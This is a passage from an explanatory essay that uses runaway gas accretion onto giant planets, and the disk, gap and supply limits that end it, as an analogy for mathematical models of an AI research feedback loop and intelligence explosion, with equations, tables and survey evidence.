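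With an exponent of −14, growth stops almost as abruptly as it started. Each doubling takes about 27,000 times as long as the one before it, so in practice the planet does not double again.

Ginzburg and Chiang follow a planet at 10 AU through these stages. During the cooling-limited runaway, the planet thins the gas around it by a factor of 10 to 100. This doesn't slow its growth at first, because more gas is available than the envelope can absorb. The gap deepens until gas flows in more slowly than the envelope can absorb it, which ends the runaway. The planet ends up at about 1 Jupiter mass if the disk's viscosity parameter α, a standard measure of turbulence, is 0.0001 or less. If α is 0.001, it reaches 2 to 3 Jupiter masses.

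In the calm case, the final mass is

M_final / M_star ≈ (Ωt)^0.07 × (H/a)^2.73 × (4πGρ/Ω²)^(1/3)

Here t is the disk's lifetime, Ω is the planet's orbital angular speed, H/a is the disk's thickness relative to the size of the orbit, and ρ is the density of the undisturbed gas. The gas supply has little influence on the planet's mass. Multiplying the density by eight only doubles the mass, and tripling the disk's lifetime adds about 8%. The disk's thickness matters more, since gaps are harder to open in a thick disk. Disks are relatively thicker farther from the star, so the theory predicts heavier planets there.

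Other assumptions lead to heavier planets. Ginzburg and Chiang report that Tanigawa and Tanaka (2016), who combined the M^(4/3) inflow with a settled one-step gap, obtained final masses of about 10 Jupiter masses, depending on the viscosity. The calm-disk theory also fits the planets around the star HR 8799 poorly. The four known giants there orbit between 14 and 68 AU and have roughly equal masses of 5 to 7 Jupiters, but the theory predicts that the outermost should have more than three times the mass of the innermost. The higher-viscosity version predicts a ratio of about 1.6, which Ginzburg and Chiang acknowledge fits better.

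### Why the disk's disappearance does not explain the final mass

In all of these models, growth finally ends when the gas has gone. But explaining a planet's final mass by the disk's dispersal alone, without gaps, would require what Ginzburg and Chiang call "unreasonable fine-tuning" of the disk's lifetime, because a planet limited only by cooling grows very fast near Jupiter's mass.

Limiting a planet's growth to the rate at which gas flows through the disk makes the coincidence less extreme but does not remove it. At a typical flow of one Jupiter mass per 100,000 years, a planet takes about 150,000 years to grow from half Jupiter's mass to twice Jupiter's mass, which is 5% of a disk lifetime of 3 million years. One planet might happen to stop growing in that interval, but many giant planets around other stars have similar masses, and their disks can't all have dispersed at just the right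 time.

Disks also fade gradually, and Tanigawa and Ikoma model this as an exponential decline in density. If a planet grows more slowly than the disk fades, it captures very little gas and stays close to its starting mass, like Neptune. If it grows much faster than the disk fades, it becomes a gas giant and keeps growing until a gap in the disk slows it down. Only a narrow range of disks falls between these two cases. Dispersal can therefore explain why some planets never became giants, but it doesn't explain well why a giant has one Jupiter mass rather than five.

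A gap in the disk slows the planet's growth long before the gas disappears. The disk can then vanish at almost any time in the next few million years and leave a planet of nearly the same mass.

### Gas may still get into the gap

All of this works only if the gap really keeps gas away from the planet. Several specialists think that it does not. Morbidelli, Szulágyi and colleagues (2014), in *Meridional circulation of gas into gaps opened by giant planets*, simulated a Jupiter-mass planet in three dimensions and found gas pouring into the gap from above and below. They explain the flow as a loop:

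1. The planet's pull is weaker high above the middle of the disk, so it can't hold the gap open there, and gas spreads in near the disk's surfaces.
2. Nothing supports this gas from below, and it falls toward the middle of the disk.
3. The planet captures part of it and pushes the rest back out of the gap.
4. The expelled gas rises toward the surface again, replacing the gas that flowed in.

Only a planet of many Jupiter masses could keep the gap open at every height. Morbidelli and colleagues estimate that gas leaking into the gap would let Jupiter double its mass in about 50,000 years, and conclude that gap opening "can not be the answer" to why giant planets stop growing. Helled and Morbidelli repeat the argument in their review, writing that about as much gas reaches the planet's orbit as flows onto the star, with or without a gap.

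Both sides allow for a similar disk, with a calm middle layer between more active surfaces through which gas drifts toward the star. Ginzburg and Chiang use this layering to explain how a disk can have almost no viscosity near the planet and still drain within a few million years. In Morbidelli and colleagues' account, gas enters the gap from the active surfaces. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether gas flowing along the surface falls into the gap or passes over it, which a theory that averages over the disk's height cannot determine.

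The simulations do not fully settle it either. When Morbidelli and colleagues doubled the resolution, which halves the artificial friction in the code, the flow into the gap also fell by half. On its own, this would suggest that the leak disappears in a perfectly calm disk. Their estimate relies on the argument that no real disk is perfectly calm, because astronomers see gas falling onto young stars and something must be moving it there. The estimate also agrees with separate simulations that include the disk's magnetic fields.

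The gap theory works only if the gap is almost empty. For a Jupiter-mass planet to take 3 million years to double its mass, the gas around it must be about 100,000 times thinner than in the undisturbed disk. Ginzburg and Chiang point out that this requirement follows from the Bondi rate alone, whatever opens the gap. If a leak kept the gas at a thousandth of its original density, the planet would double its mass in about 45,000 years.

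It is doubtful that gaps get that deep. For Ginzburg and Chiang's planet in their calm disk, the standard one-step formula that Bailey and colleagues use gives a gap where the gas is thinned by a factor of only about 110. Ginzburg and Chiang's equations leave out that formula's numerical coefficient and give a factor of about 3,000 for the same step. Their second step then thins the gas by a further factor of a few tens. Some simulations appear to support the second step, but Ginzburg and Chiang list several reasons for caution. Their gaps become about as wide as the planet's orbit, and at that width the approximations fail. Instabilities that the theory leaves out might refill the gaps. The theory also assumes that fresh gas replaces whatever the planet consumes. If gas arrives too slowly, the disk's transport of gas would set the planet's final mass instead.

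The case for a leak seems stronger, at least for planets near Jupiter's mass, because it comes from calculations that include the disk's vertical structure. But a leak leaves the original problem unsolved. If gas keeps reaching the planet nearly as fast as it flows onto the star, Jupiter should have become several times heavier than it is.

Rotation may limit a planet's growth. Gas approaching the planet has angular momentum, so it may collect in a small disk around the planet instead of falling onto it. Morbidelli and colleagues call this disk a promising place to look for the missing mechanism that slows growth. According to Ginzburg and Chiang, the outer layers of a planet above the thermal mass would spin too fast to contract without first losing angular momentum. Growth might then stop near the thermal mass for reasons unrelated to gaps.

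### Taking the smallest of several rates

Because this dispute is unresolved, modellers who simulate whole planetary systems usually calculate several limits at every time step and apply the lowest. Lorek and Lambrechts (2026), in *From planetesimals to planets with N-body simulations in the giant-planet formation region*, use three: the rate at which the envelope cools, the rate at which the planet can capture nearby gas, and the rate at which gas flows onto the star. The table gives the values, in Earth masses per million years, from their formulas for a disk 2 million years old.

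| Planet's mass (Earth masses) | Cooling of the envelope | Capture of nearby gas | Flow onto the star | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 | 720 | 2,000 | Cooling |
| 100 | 200 | 2,700 | 2,000 | Cooling |
| 200 | 3,200 | 10,000 | 2,000 | Flow |
| 318 | 20,000 | 24,000 | 2,000 | Flow |

In this example, the planet's growth is limited by how fast it cools until it reaches about 180 Earth masses, and after that by how fast the disk supplies gas. The capture of nearby gas is never the tightest limit, although it rises steeply with mass and would cause runaway growth if it were the only limit.

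This rule ends the runaway but does not determine the planet's final mass. In Lorek and Lambrechts' model, a gap slows the planet's drift through the disk but does not reduce how much gas it takes in. The flow of gas onto the star declines as the disk ages, but a planet that took all of it from 2 million years until the gas disappears at 4.1 million years would still gain nearly nine Jupiter masses. To end up with one Jupiter mass, a planet would have to reach the changeover shortly before the gas disappears.

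Zhao and colleagues also take the lowest of three rates, but they cap the planet's growth rate at 80% of the disk's local gas flow and include the gap the planet opens, which thins the gas it can capture. In one of their simulations, three giants of 163, 132 and 155 Earth masses had formed after 2 million years. Together they contained about 1.4 Jupiter masses, or roughly 8% of the gas the disk had started with or received.

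## Whether real planets show a runaway

Astronomers can test for runaway growth by counting planets of different masses. A core that never reaches the critical mass should end up at around 10 Earth masses, while a planet that enters the runaway should soon pass 100. If planets grow quickly through the masses in between, a disk will rarely disperse in time to leave one there, and surveys should find few planets between about 20 and 80 Earth masses. Astronomers call this predicted shortage a desert.

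A survey tests for a runaway only indirectly, because it shows the masses at which planets stopped growing, not how fast they grew. Under Ginzburg and Chiang's cooling law, a planet takes about 1.2 million years to grow from 20 to 80 Earth masses and spends about 950,000 of those years below 40. A fair number of disks should disperse during that first doubling, leaving planets between 20 and 40 Earth masses. The test therefore works better above 40, where the desert should be emptiest unless something other than the loss of the disk stops planets there.

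### Two microlensing surveys

The most relevant counts come from microlensing, which can find fairly small planets on orbits like Jupiter's. When one star passes almost exactly in front of another, its gravity focuses the more distant star's light, making that star look brighter for weeks or months. A planet orbiting the nearer star can change the brightness for a few hours or days, and the shape of that change gives the ratio of the planet's mass to its star's.

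*Microlensing Results Challenge the Core Accretion Runaway Growth Scenario for Gas Giants* (Suzuki, Bennett and colleagues, 2018) compares 30 planets found by microlensing with two computer models of planet populations. The planets came from a survey of 1,474 microlensing events and from smaller, earlier samples. Each model grows planets in thousands of simulated disks with different properties. The team worked out which simulated planets the real observations would have detected.

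Both models predicted about ten times too few planets at mass ratios between 0.0001 and 0.0004. For a typical star in the sample, with 0.6 solar masses, that range is 20 to 80 Earth masses. The combined sample has seven planets in roughly this range. Under the model that came closest, the chance of finding so many was only about 1 in 4,300. Follow-up observations of one planet in the sample put its mass at 39 ± 8 Earth masses, well inside the supposed desert.

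Suzuki and colleagues looked for changes that would fix the models. With the planets kept on fixed orbits, the models still produced seven to ten times too few middle-mass planets. One model matched the observed number when it had a calmer disk, with about a third of the usual viscosity, and gaps that reduced the inflow of gas. But it then produced too few heavy planets.

A later survey's results were closer to the prediction. *Microlensing events indicate that super-Earth exoplanets are common in Jupiter-like orbits* (Zang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 63 planets from 60 events that the Korea Microlensing Telescope Network observed. The planet-to-star mass ratios form two groups, with peaks at about 7 and 770 times the Earth-to-Sun ratio. For a star of 0.6 solar masses, those peaks correspond to planets of roughly 4 and 460 Earth masses. The lighter group is about eleven times as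 common, as expected if most cores never reach the runaway.

Zang and colleagues tested whether chance could produce the two peaks by generating a million artificial surveys from a single power law, a smooth curve with no peaks. Only 160 of these favoured a double-peaked curve as strongly as the real data did, which gives a false-alarm probability of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴.

That number applies to the whole curve, not just the dip in the middle. Part of the double-peaked curve's better fit comes from its drop at both ends, where the survey found fewer planets than the power law predicts. The dip lies at about 50 to 200 Earth masses for a star of 0.6 solar masses, and the survey found three planets there.

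The dip only partly overlaps with the predicted desert. Zang and colleagues list seven planets with mass ratios equivalent to about 20 to 50 Earth masses, and none from there until about 120. Both samples therefore include planets in the lower part of the desert. The samples differ mostly in the upper part and just above it, where Suzuki and colleagues had eight planets between roughly 70 and 220 Earth masses.

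### Why the surveys may disagree

The small number of planets could explain much of the disagreement. Zhang (2025), in *The Brown-dwarf Desert Persists as a Mass-ratio Desert around Low-mass Stars*, combined planets from the same two survey programmes and found that the dip was not statistically significant. Zhang also suggests that each survey's analysis may have introduced its own errors.

Zang and colleagues used an algorithm that found many planets people had missed in the same data. Searching by eye had found 29 of the 43 planets with higher mass ratios, but only 9 of the 20 with lower ones. A survey done by eye would need a large correction for missed planets, and an error in that correction could change the shape of the curve.

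Mass ratios may also hide a real desert. *The Giant Planet Mass Function Across Stellar Mass and Metallicity* (2026) notes that astronomers know the masses of the stars in these samples only statistically, with typical values of 0.05 to 0.8 times the Sun's. A mass ratio of 0.0002 would mean a planet of about 53 Earth masses around a star of 0.8 solar masses, but only about 7 around a star of 0.1. Combining planets around stars of different masses could therefore fill in a gap that exists at each stellar mass. To settle this, astronomers need the masses of most of the stars. *Mass Production of 2023 KMTNet Microlensing Planets I* (2026) treats that as a longer-term goal and describes the two groups of planets as an initial result.

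Even two well-established peaks would not prove that planets grew rapidly through the gap between them. Zang and colleagues accept that two separate processes could produce the same peaks as a single process with a runaway. Some giants may form by gravitational instability, in which part of a massive disk collapses under its own gravity without first building a core. This process makes planets above about 100 Earth masses but no small rocky ones, which would have to form another way.

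### Other ways of counting

Planets closer to their stars show no clear desert either. *No Sub-Saturn-mass Planet Desert in the CORALIE/HARPS Radial-velocity Sample* (Bennett, Ranc and Fernandes, 2021) reanalysed a survey of 822 stars that detects planets by their stars' wobble. The paper found no significant shortage between 10 and 100 Earth masses on orbits within about 3 AU, and concluded that the runaway has no large influence on planets' final masses. That conclusion may go too far, because the best-fitting curves contain narrow dips and the data are too sparse to show whether these are real. The survey is better evidence against the wide, deep desert in the models than against a narrow one.

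*OGLE-2018-BLG-1185b* (Kondo, Yee and colleagues, 2021) describes a study that used observations of young disks to infer planets 9 to 99 AU from their stars. The study found more planets below Jupiter's mass than runaway models produce. But nobody has seen most of these planets, and something else may have caused the rings and gaps in the disks.

Models with a runaway can still do well on other tests. In *Reproducing the stellar-mass dependence of the giant planet occurrence rate* (Johnston, Panić and colleagues, 2026), a planet's growth rate rises as the fourth power of its mass until the gas supply limits it. The simulated giants occur about as often as real ones around stars of different masses. But this test counts only planets that became giants, so a model in which planets grow more slowly through the middle masses might pass it too.

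### Jupiter's dates and Saturn's mass

Meteorites may record how long Jupiter took to grow. In *Age of Jupiter inferred from the distinct genetics and formation times of meteorites* (2017), Kruijer and colleagues used molybdenum and tungsten isotopes to show that meteorites come from two separate reservoirs of material. The reservoirs stayed apart from about 1 million to 3–4 million years after the Solar System began to form, most plausibly because the growing Jupiter lay between them. On this reading, Jupiter reached about 20 Earth masses within the first million years, but took at least 3 to 4 million years to reach about 50.

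Jupiter would then have spent at least two million years on growth that takes about 1.1 million under the cooling law. Two or three times as much dust in the envelope would be enough to explain the difference.

The same dates also imply that Jupiter's growth sped up later. When it reached 50 Earth masses, it still had about 270 to gain before the gas disappeared. Even if the disk lasted 10 million years, Jupiter must have grown at least two and a half times as fast after reaching 50 Earth masses as before.

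This evidence is weakest on Jupiter's mass, because meteorites give only dates. The masses come from models of how massive a planet must be to block material drifting through the disk and to start scattering bodies across its orbit. A barrier in the disk other than Jupiter might have separated the two reservoirs.

Heat from infalling solids could also have slowed Jupiter's growth, which Suzuki and colleagues give as one possible reason their models fail. *On the mass of gas giant planets* (Helled, 2023) extends this idea and argues that the runaway starts only at about 100 Earth masses. Saturn has 95, so it may never have reached the runaway.

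Evidence from the two planets' interiors is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Saturn has a third of Jupiter's mass but more than four fifths of its radius, which *Giant planet interiors and atmospheres* (2024) attributes to Saturn's larger share of heavy elements. In recent models, both planets have "fuzzy" cores that blend into the layers above. Such cores could have formed if solids and gas arrived together over a long period. However, astronomers still don't know how much heavy-element material each planet contains or exactly how it is distributed, so they can't tell from the interiors when a runaway began.

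A late start to runaway growth would move the desert to higher masses. Growing planets would spend longer between 20 and 80 Earth masses, where Suzuki and colleagues found many, and would become scarce only above about 100. The dip that Zang and colleagues found covers part of that range. This explanation would reconcile much of the evidence, but it is based on very few planets.

### Planets that are still growing

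Astronomers can also measure the growth of a few young planets directly. The star PDS 70, about 5 million years old, has two giant planets, b and c, inside a wide gap in its disk. Hydrogen falling onto a planet gives off red light at the Hα wavelength, and its brightness indicates how fast the planet is gaining mass.

*Magellan Adaptive Optics Imaging of PDS 70* (2018) gave the first estimate of PDS 70 b's accretion rate, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten in either direction. Close, Males and colleagues later measured the rates of both PDS 70 b and c in *Three Years of High-Contrast Imaging of the PDS 70 b and c* (2025). In *Wide Separation Planets In Time (WISPIT)* (2025), Close, van Capelleveen and colleagues found a similar rate for a third planet, WISPIT 2b, which has about 5.3 Jupiter masses. *Spectral Energy Distributions of Disc-Embedded Accreting Protoplanets* (2024) instead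 modelled the infrared and radio light of PDS 70 c and found a far higher rate.

| Planet | Method | Growth (Jupiter masses per million years) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDS 70 b | Hα, 2018 | 0.001–0.1 | *Magellan Adaptive Optics Imaging of PDS 70* |
| PDS 70 b | Hα, 2024 | 0.0013 | Close and colleagues |
| PDS 70 c | Hα, 2024 | 0.0015 | Close and colleagues |
| PDS 70 c | Infrared and radio model | 0.6 | *Spectral Energy Distributions of Disc-Embedded Accreting Protoplanets* |
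| WISPIT 2b | Hα, 2025 | 0.0024 | Close and colleagues |

The two recent figures for PDS 70 c differ by a factor of 400, and both depend on assumptions. Dust may hide much of the Hα light, and the formula that converts its brightness into a growth rate is uncertain. Switching from one published formula to another raised the result for the PDS 70 planets about tenfold. The figure of 0.6 is the planet's assumed mass divided by its age. The modellers then showed that this rate was compatible with the light they observed. *Feeding the Circumplanetary Disk* (2026) still lists both sets of rates, which differ by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

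A single measurement may also catch a planet at an unusual moment. The Hα light from PDS 70 b fell by more than three quarters between 2022 and 2023, while the Hα light from PDS 70 c more than doubled over the following year. *Ultraviolet Imaging of SR 12 c with HST/WFC3* (2026) describes large changes over several years in another young planet. If planets take in much of their gas in short bursts, the rate at most times will be lower than the average rate.

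None of these planets is in a runaway now. Even the highest rate in the table is far below the 10 Jupiter masses per million years that a typical disk could supply. If the Hα rates are right, all three planets grew a few hundred times faster on average in the past than they do today. Their growth would have almost stopped even though gas remains. The star PDS 70 still takes in about 0.06 Jupiter masses per million years, according to a figure that Close, Males and colleagues quote. If the infrared rate is right, however, PDS 70 c has barely slowed down.

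These measurements cannot show how the rapid growth began, because all three planets have probably passed Jupiter's mass. Catching a planet earlier would take luck, because if the fast phase lasts about 140,000 years in a disk that survives for 3 million years, fewer than one in twenty future giants would be in that phase at any given time.

### How secure the sudden growth is

We can be fairly confident that a planet's growth accelerates. This follows from how gravity and heat loss work in a heavy envelope, and the meteorite dates also require it, if they do track Jupiter. It is much less certain that the acceleration starts at 20 or 30 Earth masses and carries planets quickly to Jupiter's mass, because surveys keep finding planets between those masses, where this version predicts almost none.

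How much Jupiter grew in a runaway also depends on the mass at which the runaway began. If it began at 33 Earth masses, as in the low-dust simulation, Jupiter's mass would have doubled a little more than three times during the runaway. If it began at 100, the mass would have doubled less than twice, and most of Jupiter's growth from a small core would have happened at an ordinary pace. For the comparison with AI, the mechanism that accelerates planets' growth is therefore well understood, but the observational evidence that such growth is sudden over a wide range of sizes is weak.

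## How a limited supply caps accelerating growth

The equation dX/dt = kX^p describes both a planet's growth in its runaway phase and the growth in many models of an AI takeoff. The values of k and p are disputed for both, but the general effect of a shortage on this kind of growth doesn't depend on their exact values.

### When the formula reaches infinity

To solve the equation, divide both sides by X^p and add up the changes from the starting size X0 to the current size X. This gives

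X0^(1−p) − X^(1−p) = (p − 1)kt

If p is above 1, X^(1−p) shrinks as X grows, and it reaches zero only when X is infinite. That happens at the blow-up time:

t* = X0^(1−p) / ((p − 1)k)

This formula gives the 5,000 years calculated earlier for a planet of Jupiter's mass limited only by cooling. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, show that anything growing at least as fast as kX^p must blow up by time t*. There is no blow-up if p is 1 or less and k stays bounded.

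The time left before blow-up also equals 1 divided by the product of (p − 1) and the current proportional growth rate. A quantity growing at 10% a year has 10 years left if p is 2, but 100 years if p is 1.1. The exponent determines how much of the growth comes at the end. Halfway through the time to blow-up, a quantity is only 41% larger than at the start if p is 3, twice as large if p is 2, and about a thousand times larger if p is 1.1. A weak runaway, with p only slightly above 1, looks almost exponential for most of its course, so it may well reach a limit before anyone can distinguish it from exponential growth.

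World population once followed such a curve. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) describes how, in 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates. Their curve had an exponent of about 2 and reached infinity in late 2026. The exact day, 13 November, was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The formula stayed fairly accurate until about 1993, but for 2020 it gives about 27 billion people, more than three times the real number.

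Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, repeated the exercise with newer data and put the blow-up at 2052, plus or minus ten years. They regard a blow-up date as a sign that the nature of growth must change around or before that time. By 2001, the population's growth rate had already been falling for three decades. The population took 47 years to double from 2 to 4 billion and about 48 years to double again to 8 billion, so the runaway growth had ended.

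The runaway in human population ended without a supply running out. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. In the equation, this lowered k. A runaway can therefore end while its inputs are still plentiful.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that some measures can actually become infinite. For example, the average time between a system's errors becomes infinite if it stops making them, even though its accuracy has only reached 100%. For physical quantities such as a planet's mass, and probably for most useful measures of AI, a blow-up means that the equation stops being valid at some earlier point. The four limits below are ways this can happen.

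### A stock that runs out

Suppose that a total amount S exists and that growth slows in proportion to the share remaining:

dX/dt = kX^p × (1 − X/S)

Take p = 2, a starting size of 1 and k = 1 per year. Without the limit, X would blow up after exactly one year. With it, the time in years to reach size X is

t = 1 − 1/X + (1/S) × ln[X(S − 1)/(S − X)]

| Stock S | Years to reach half of S | Years to reach 90% of S | Fastest growth (units per year) |
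|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.020 | 1.33 | 15 |
| 100 | 1.026 | 1.06 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 1.005 | 1.01 | 150,000 |

In a runaway, the stock sets the final size but has almost no effect on when the rise happens. Increasing the stock from 10 to 1,000 makes the final size a hundred times larger but moves the halfway point by only about five days. With exponential growth (p = 1) and the same k, that increase would move the halfway point from 2.2 years to 6.9 years.

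The curve also gives little warning. Growth is fastest when X has reached p/(p + 1) of the stock, which is half for exponential growth, two thirds for p = 2 and three quarters for p = 3. In the example with a stock of 1,000, X takes almost a year to reach a tenth of the stock and then about five days to reach nine tenths.

The factor (1 − X/S) reflects the assumption that a half-empty supply delivers half as fast as a full one. If growth instead continued at full speed until the supply ran out, it would stop more abruptly, but at the same level and at nearly the same time.

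### A ceiling on the supply rate

Now suppose that the stock is ample but that no more than F units can arrive per year:

dX/dt = kX^p or F, whichever is smaller

X follows the runaway curve until it reaches (F/k)^(1/p), then grows at a constant rate. With the same numbers as before and a ceiling of 100 a year, the change comes at size 10, after 0.9 years. Growing from 10 to 20 then takes 0.1 years, and from 20 to 40 takes 0.2. Each doubling now takes twice as long as the last, whereas in the runaway it took half as long.

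A ceiling of 10,000 a year would delay the change by only about a month, to 0.99 years, when X has reached 100. Growth after that would be a hundred times faster than under the lower ceiling, though neither ceiling would ever stop it.

Forethought distinguishes this ceiling, which turns a runaway into linear growth, from a limit on percentage growth, which turns it into exponential growth. Growth would also be exponential if an industry built new factories fast enough to raise the ceiling by a steady percentage each year. The ceiling would then still end the acceleration, but growth could remain very fast.

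### A supply that growth makes thinner

Growth can also reduce the supply it depends on. If the density of the supply falls as X^(−q), the growth rate becomes

dX/dt = kX^p × X^(−q) = kX^(p−q)

The effective exponent is p − q. Growth still runs away if this is above 1, though less steeply, and the runaway ends if it is 1 or below. When a planet opens a gap in its disk, p is 2 and q is 2 or 4, depending on how calm the disk is.

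Suppose that in the running example the supply thins with q = 4 once X passes 10. The growth rate is then 10,000/X². The next three doublings take 0.23, 1.9 and 15 years. X never stops growing, but it slows so much that it effectively has a final size.

How the supply thins also matters. Rosenthal, Chiang and colleagues (2020), in *How Consumption and Repulsion Set Planetary Gap Depths*, model a planet that both captures nearby gas and pushes it away. In a turbulent disk, the planet at first captures nearly all the gas that drifts toward it, so the gas missing from the gap has gone into the planet, which quickly outgrows Jupiter. In a calm disk, most of the missing gas has been pushed aside and adds nothing to the planet's mass. Planets of very different masses can therefore have equally deep gaps.

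AI research depletes its own supply of ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that researchers can find each idea only once and have already made some of the easiest gains. For example, they have removed duplicated text from training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Later improvements take more effort, which lowers the growth exponent just as a gap does.

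### A deadline

A deadline leaves the growth law unchanged until time T and then stops growth altogether:

dX/dt = kX^p before T, and 0 afterwards

In the running example, a deadline of T years gives a final size of 1/(1 − T), as long as T is less than 1. The final size is 2 if growth stops after 0.5 years, 10 if it stops after 0.9 years, and 100 if it stops after 0.99 years. If the deadline were equally likely to fall at any moment in the first two years, there would be a 45% chance that it stopped growth at a size below 10 and a 5% chance that it stopped growth at a size above 10. In the other 50% of cases, the blow-up date would come first, and some other limit would have to set the final size.

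A deadline therefore mostly determines whether a runaway happens, and rarely how far it goes, as with the loss of a planet's gas disk.

The next table shows the same quantity under each limit. The stock is 1,000, the ceiling is 100 a year, the thinning starts at size 10 with q = 4, and the deadline is at 0.8 years.

| Years | No limit | Stock | Ceiling on rate | Thinning supply | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
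| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.8 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | Blow-up | 184 | 20 | 16 | 5 |
| 2 | – | 1,000 | 120 | 32 | 5 |
| 10 | – | 1,000 | 920 | 65 | 5 |

After half a year, all the columns agree to the nearest whole number, so nobody could tell from the growth up to then which limit it would eventually reach.

### Gas is consumed, but chips are durable

The gas that a planet captures becomes part of the planet. It can add to the planet's mass only once, so the planet can't gain more mass than the disk contains. The stock equation describes this situation.

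Chips are different because computing doesn't use them up. A chip that runs for a year can run for another, but developers can't save its idle hours for later. A fixed stock of chips is therefore a ceiling on a supply rate. It limits how much computing developers can do per year but sets no fixed limit on the total over time.

Chips wear out. SpaceDaily cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9%. At that rate, half of the chips would still work after about seven years. Estimates of useful life are often shorter. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts it at one to three years, while Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, defends a figure of four to six years. If factories delivered chips at a constant rate and each chip lasted three years, the stock would level off at three years' worth of deliveries. In a takeoff lasting a year or so, wear would matter much less than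 the number of chips available at the start.

A chip also can't do two jobs at once. In Tadepalli's model, AI systems and people divide up the many tasks that research requires. Suppose the chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers, alongside 1,000 people. Once AI can do half of the tasks, together they do the work of 2,000 researchers. Teaching AI the other half adds nothing, because the same chips would have to cover more tasks. The total rises again only if each chip does more work.

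### Reusable data and ideas

Training a model doesn't use up the data or the algorithm. Developers can train every new model on the same data and run a better algorithm on every chip at once. An AI company that doubled its chips could therefore use its existing data and algorithms on the new ones.

This weakens the comparison with a disk, but data and ideas are still limited. A model that has already learned most of what a dataset can teach needs new data to learn much more, and the next improvement requires ideas that nobody has found yet. A planet's captured gas and the gas still available come from the same fixed total, whereas ideas already found in AI remain useful forever, even as new ones become rarer. A slowdown in discovery therefore need not reduce what the existing chips can do.

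### AI research labour comes from the process itself

AI differs most from a planet in that it can produce one of its own inputs, research labour. If AI systems can do research, research labour equals the computing power available to run them multiplied by how efficiently they use it. Better software then has the same effect as hiring more researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that, with research fully automated, the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply this workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow by that much.

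Forethought shows how this changes the growth equation. Let A be the efficiency of the AI systems and C the computing power that runs them. Then

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Here δ is a constant, and λ measures how much research speeds up when labour is added. It is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The growing workforce adds λ to the growth exponent, and the increasing difficulty of finding ideas subtracts β, much as a gap subtracts q for a planet. If λ is larger than β, efficiency runs away even though the number of chips never changes.

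In this model, the stock of chips, C, affects when a runaway happens but doesn't limit efficiency, whereas a stock of gas limits how far a runaway goes and barely changes its timing. C appears only in the constant in front of A, so having fewer chips slows the whole process without lowering the exponent. If λ is 1, halving the chips doubles the time to blow-up, and if λ is 0.5, it makes that time about 1.4 times as long. The model covers only efficiency, not whether AI systems become more intelligent, and it leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments.

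Models of human population often assume a similar limit, the carrying capacity, which is the largest population the environment can support. Johansen and Sornette consider a growing population that raises this capacity by inventing tools, farming and medicine. If the capacity rises faster than the population, growth runs away instead of levelling off. *Extreme events in population dynamics with functional carrying capacity* (2012) also finds that a cooperating population that builds up its own capacity can grow to infinity in finite time, though it predicts that competition will replace cooperation before then.

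A growing supply removes the cap only if it keeps pace with X. In the stock example, if S always stayed ten times as large as X, the factor (1 − X/S) would remain at 0.9, and X would blow up after 1.11 years instead of one. If S grew only as ten times the square root of X, growth would stop at 100, ten times the limit set by the original stock.

### Whether better algorithms can replace more chips

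A fixed number of chips can support growth of this kind only if better algorithms keep increasing what those chips can do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) questions how far this can go, arguing that most algorithmic progress so far has favoured large training runs. An improvement may therefore do little for a developer who can't afford to train at that scale. In the extreme case the paper considers, better algorithms raise an AI model's capabilities only while there is enough computing power to use them. Automated researchers might then discover excellent algorithms but still have to wait for more chips, so the stock of chips would again limit how far growth could go.

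The paper also suggests that an AI system that had to improve itself on a fixed number of chips might get around this by looking for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Past progress is weak evidence about how well that would work, because leading developers have gained computing power almost every year and so have had less need to search for such algorithms.

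## The feedback loop in AI research and its threshold

Once AI systems do AI research, progress on a fixed number of chips could keep accelerating or slow down, depending on whether the supply of automated research labour grows fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists modelled this balance long before anyone applied the model to AI.

### From Jones's equation to a feedback loop

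The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. Applied to AI, its central equation is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where L is the amount of research labour. As before, A is algorithmic efficiency, δ is a constant, λ reflects duplicated effort and β reflects ideas getting harder to find. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 52% faster. If β is 0.4, then once efficiency has doubled, the same team improves it at a percentage rate about 24% lower than before.

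A research team of fixed size therefore makes slower and slower progress. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same pace has taken many more researchers, as Chan and colleagues note. For efficiency to grow at a steady percentage rate, research labour has to grow too, and the equation gives the ratio between the two:

r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research labour

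This ratio is the returns to research effort. If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice each time research effort doubles.

Once AI does all the research, L becomes C × A, the computing power that runs the AI researchers multiplied by their efficiency. This turns Jones's equation into the one from Forethought in the previous section. With C fixed, its growth exponent is

p = 1 + λ − β

Growth runs away when p is above 1, which is the same condition as r above 1.

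The letter r has two meanings in this literature. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Forethought uses it for the exponent called p here. A loop with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 has an r of 1.5 by the usual definition and 1.2 by Forethought's. Both versions cross 1 at the same point, so mixing them up changes how fast a runaway seems to be, but not whether there is one.

Even with the usual definition, r doesn't determine the speed. A loop with λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2 also has an r of 1.5, but its p is only 1.1, so it accelerates about half as strongly.

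### One loop above the threshold and one below

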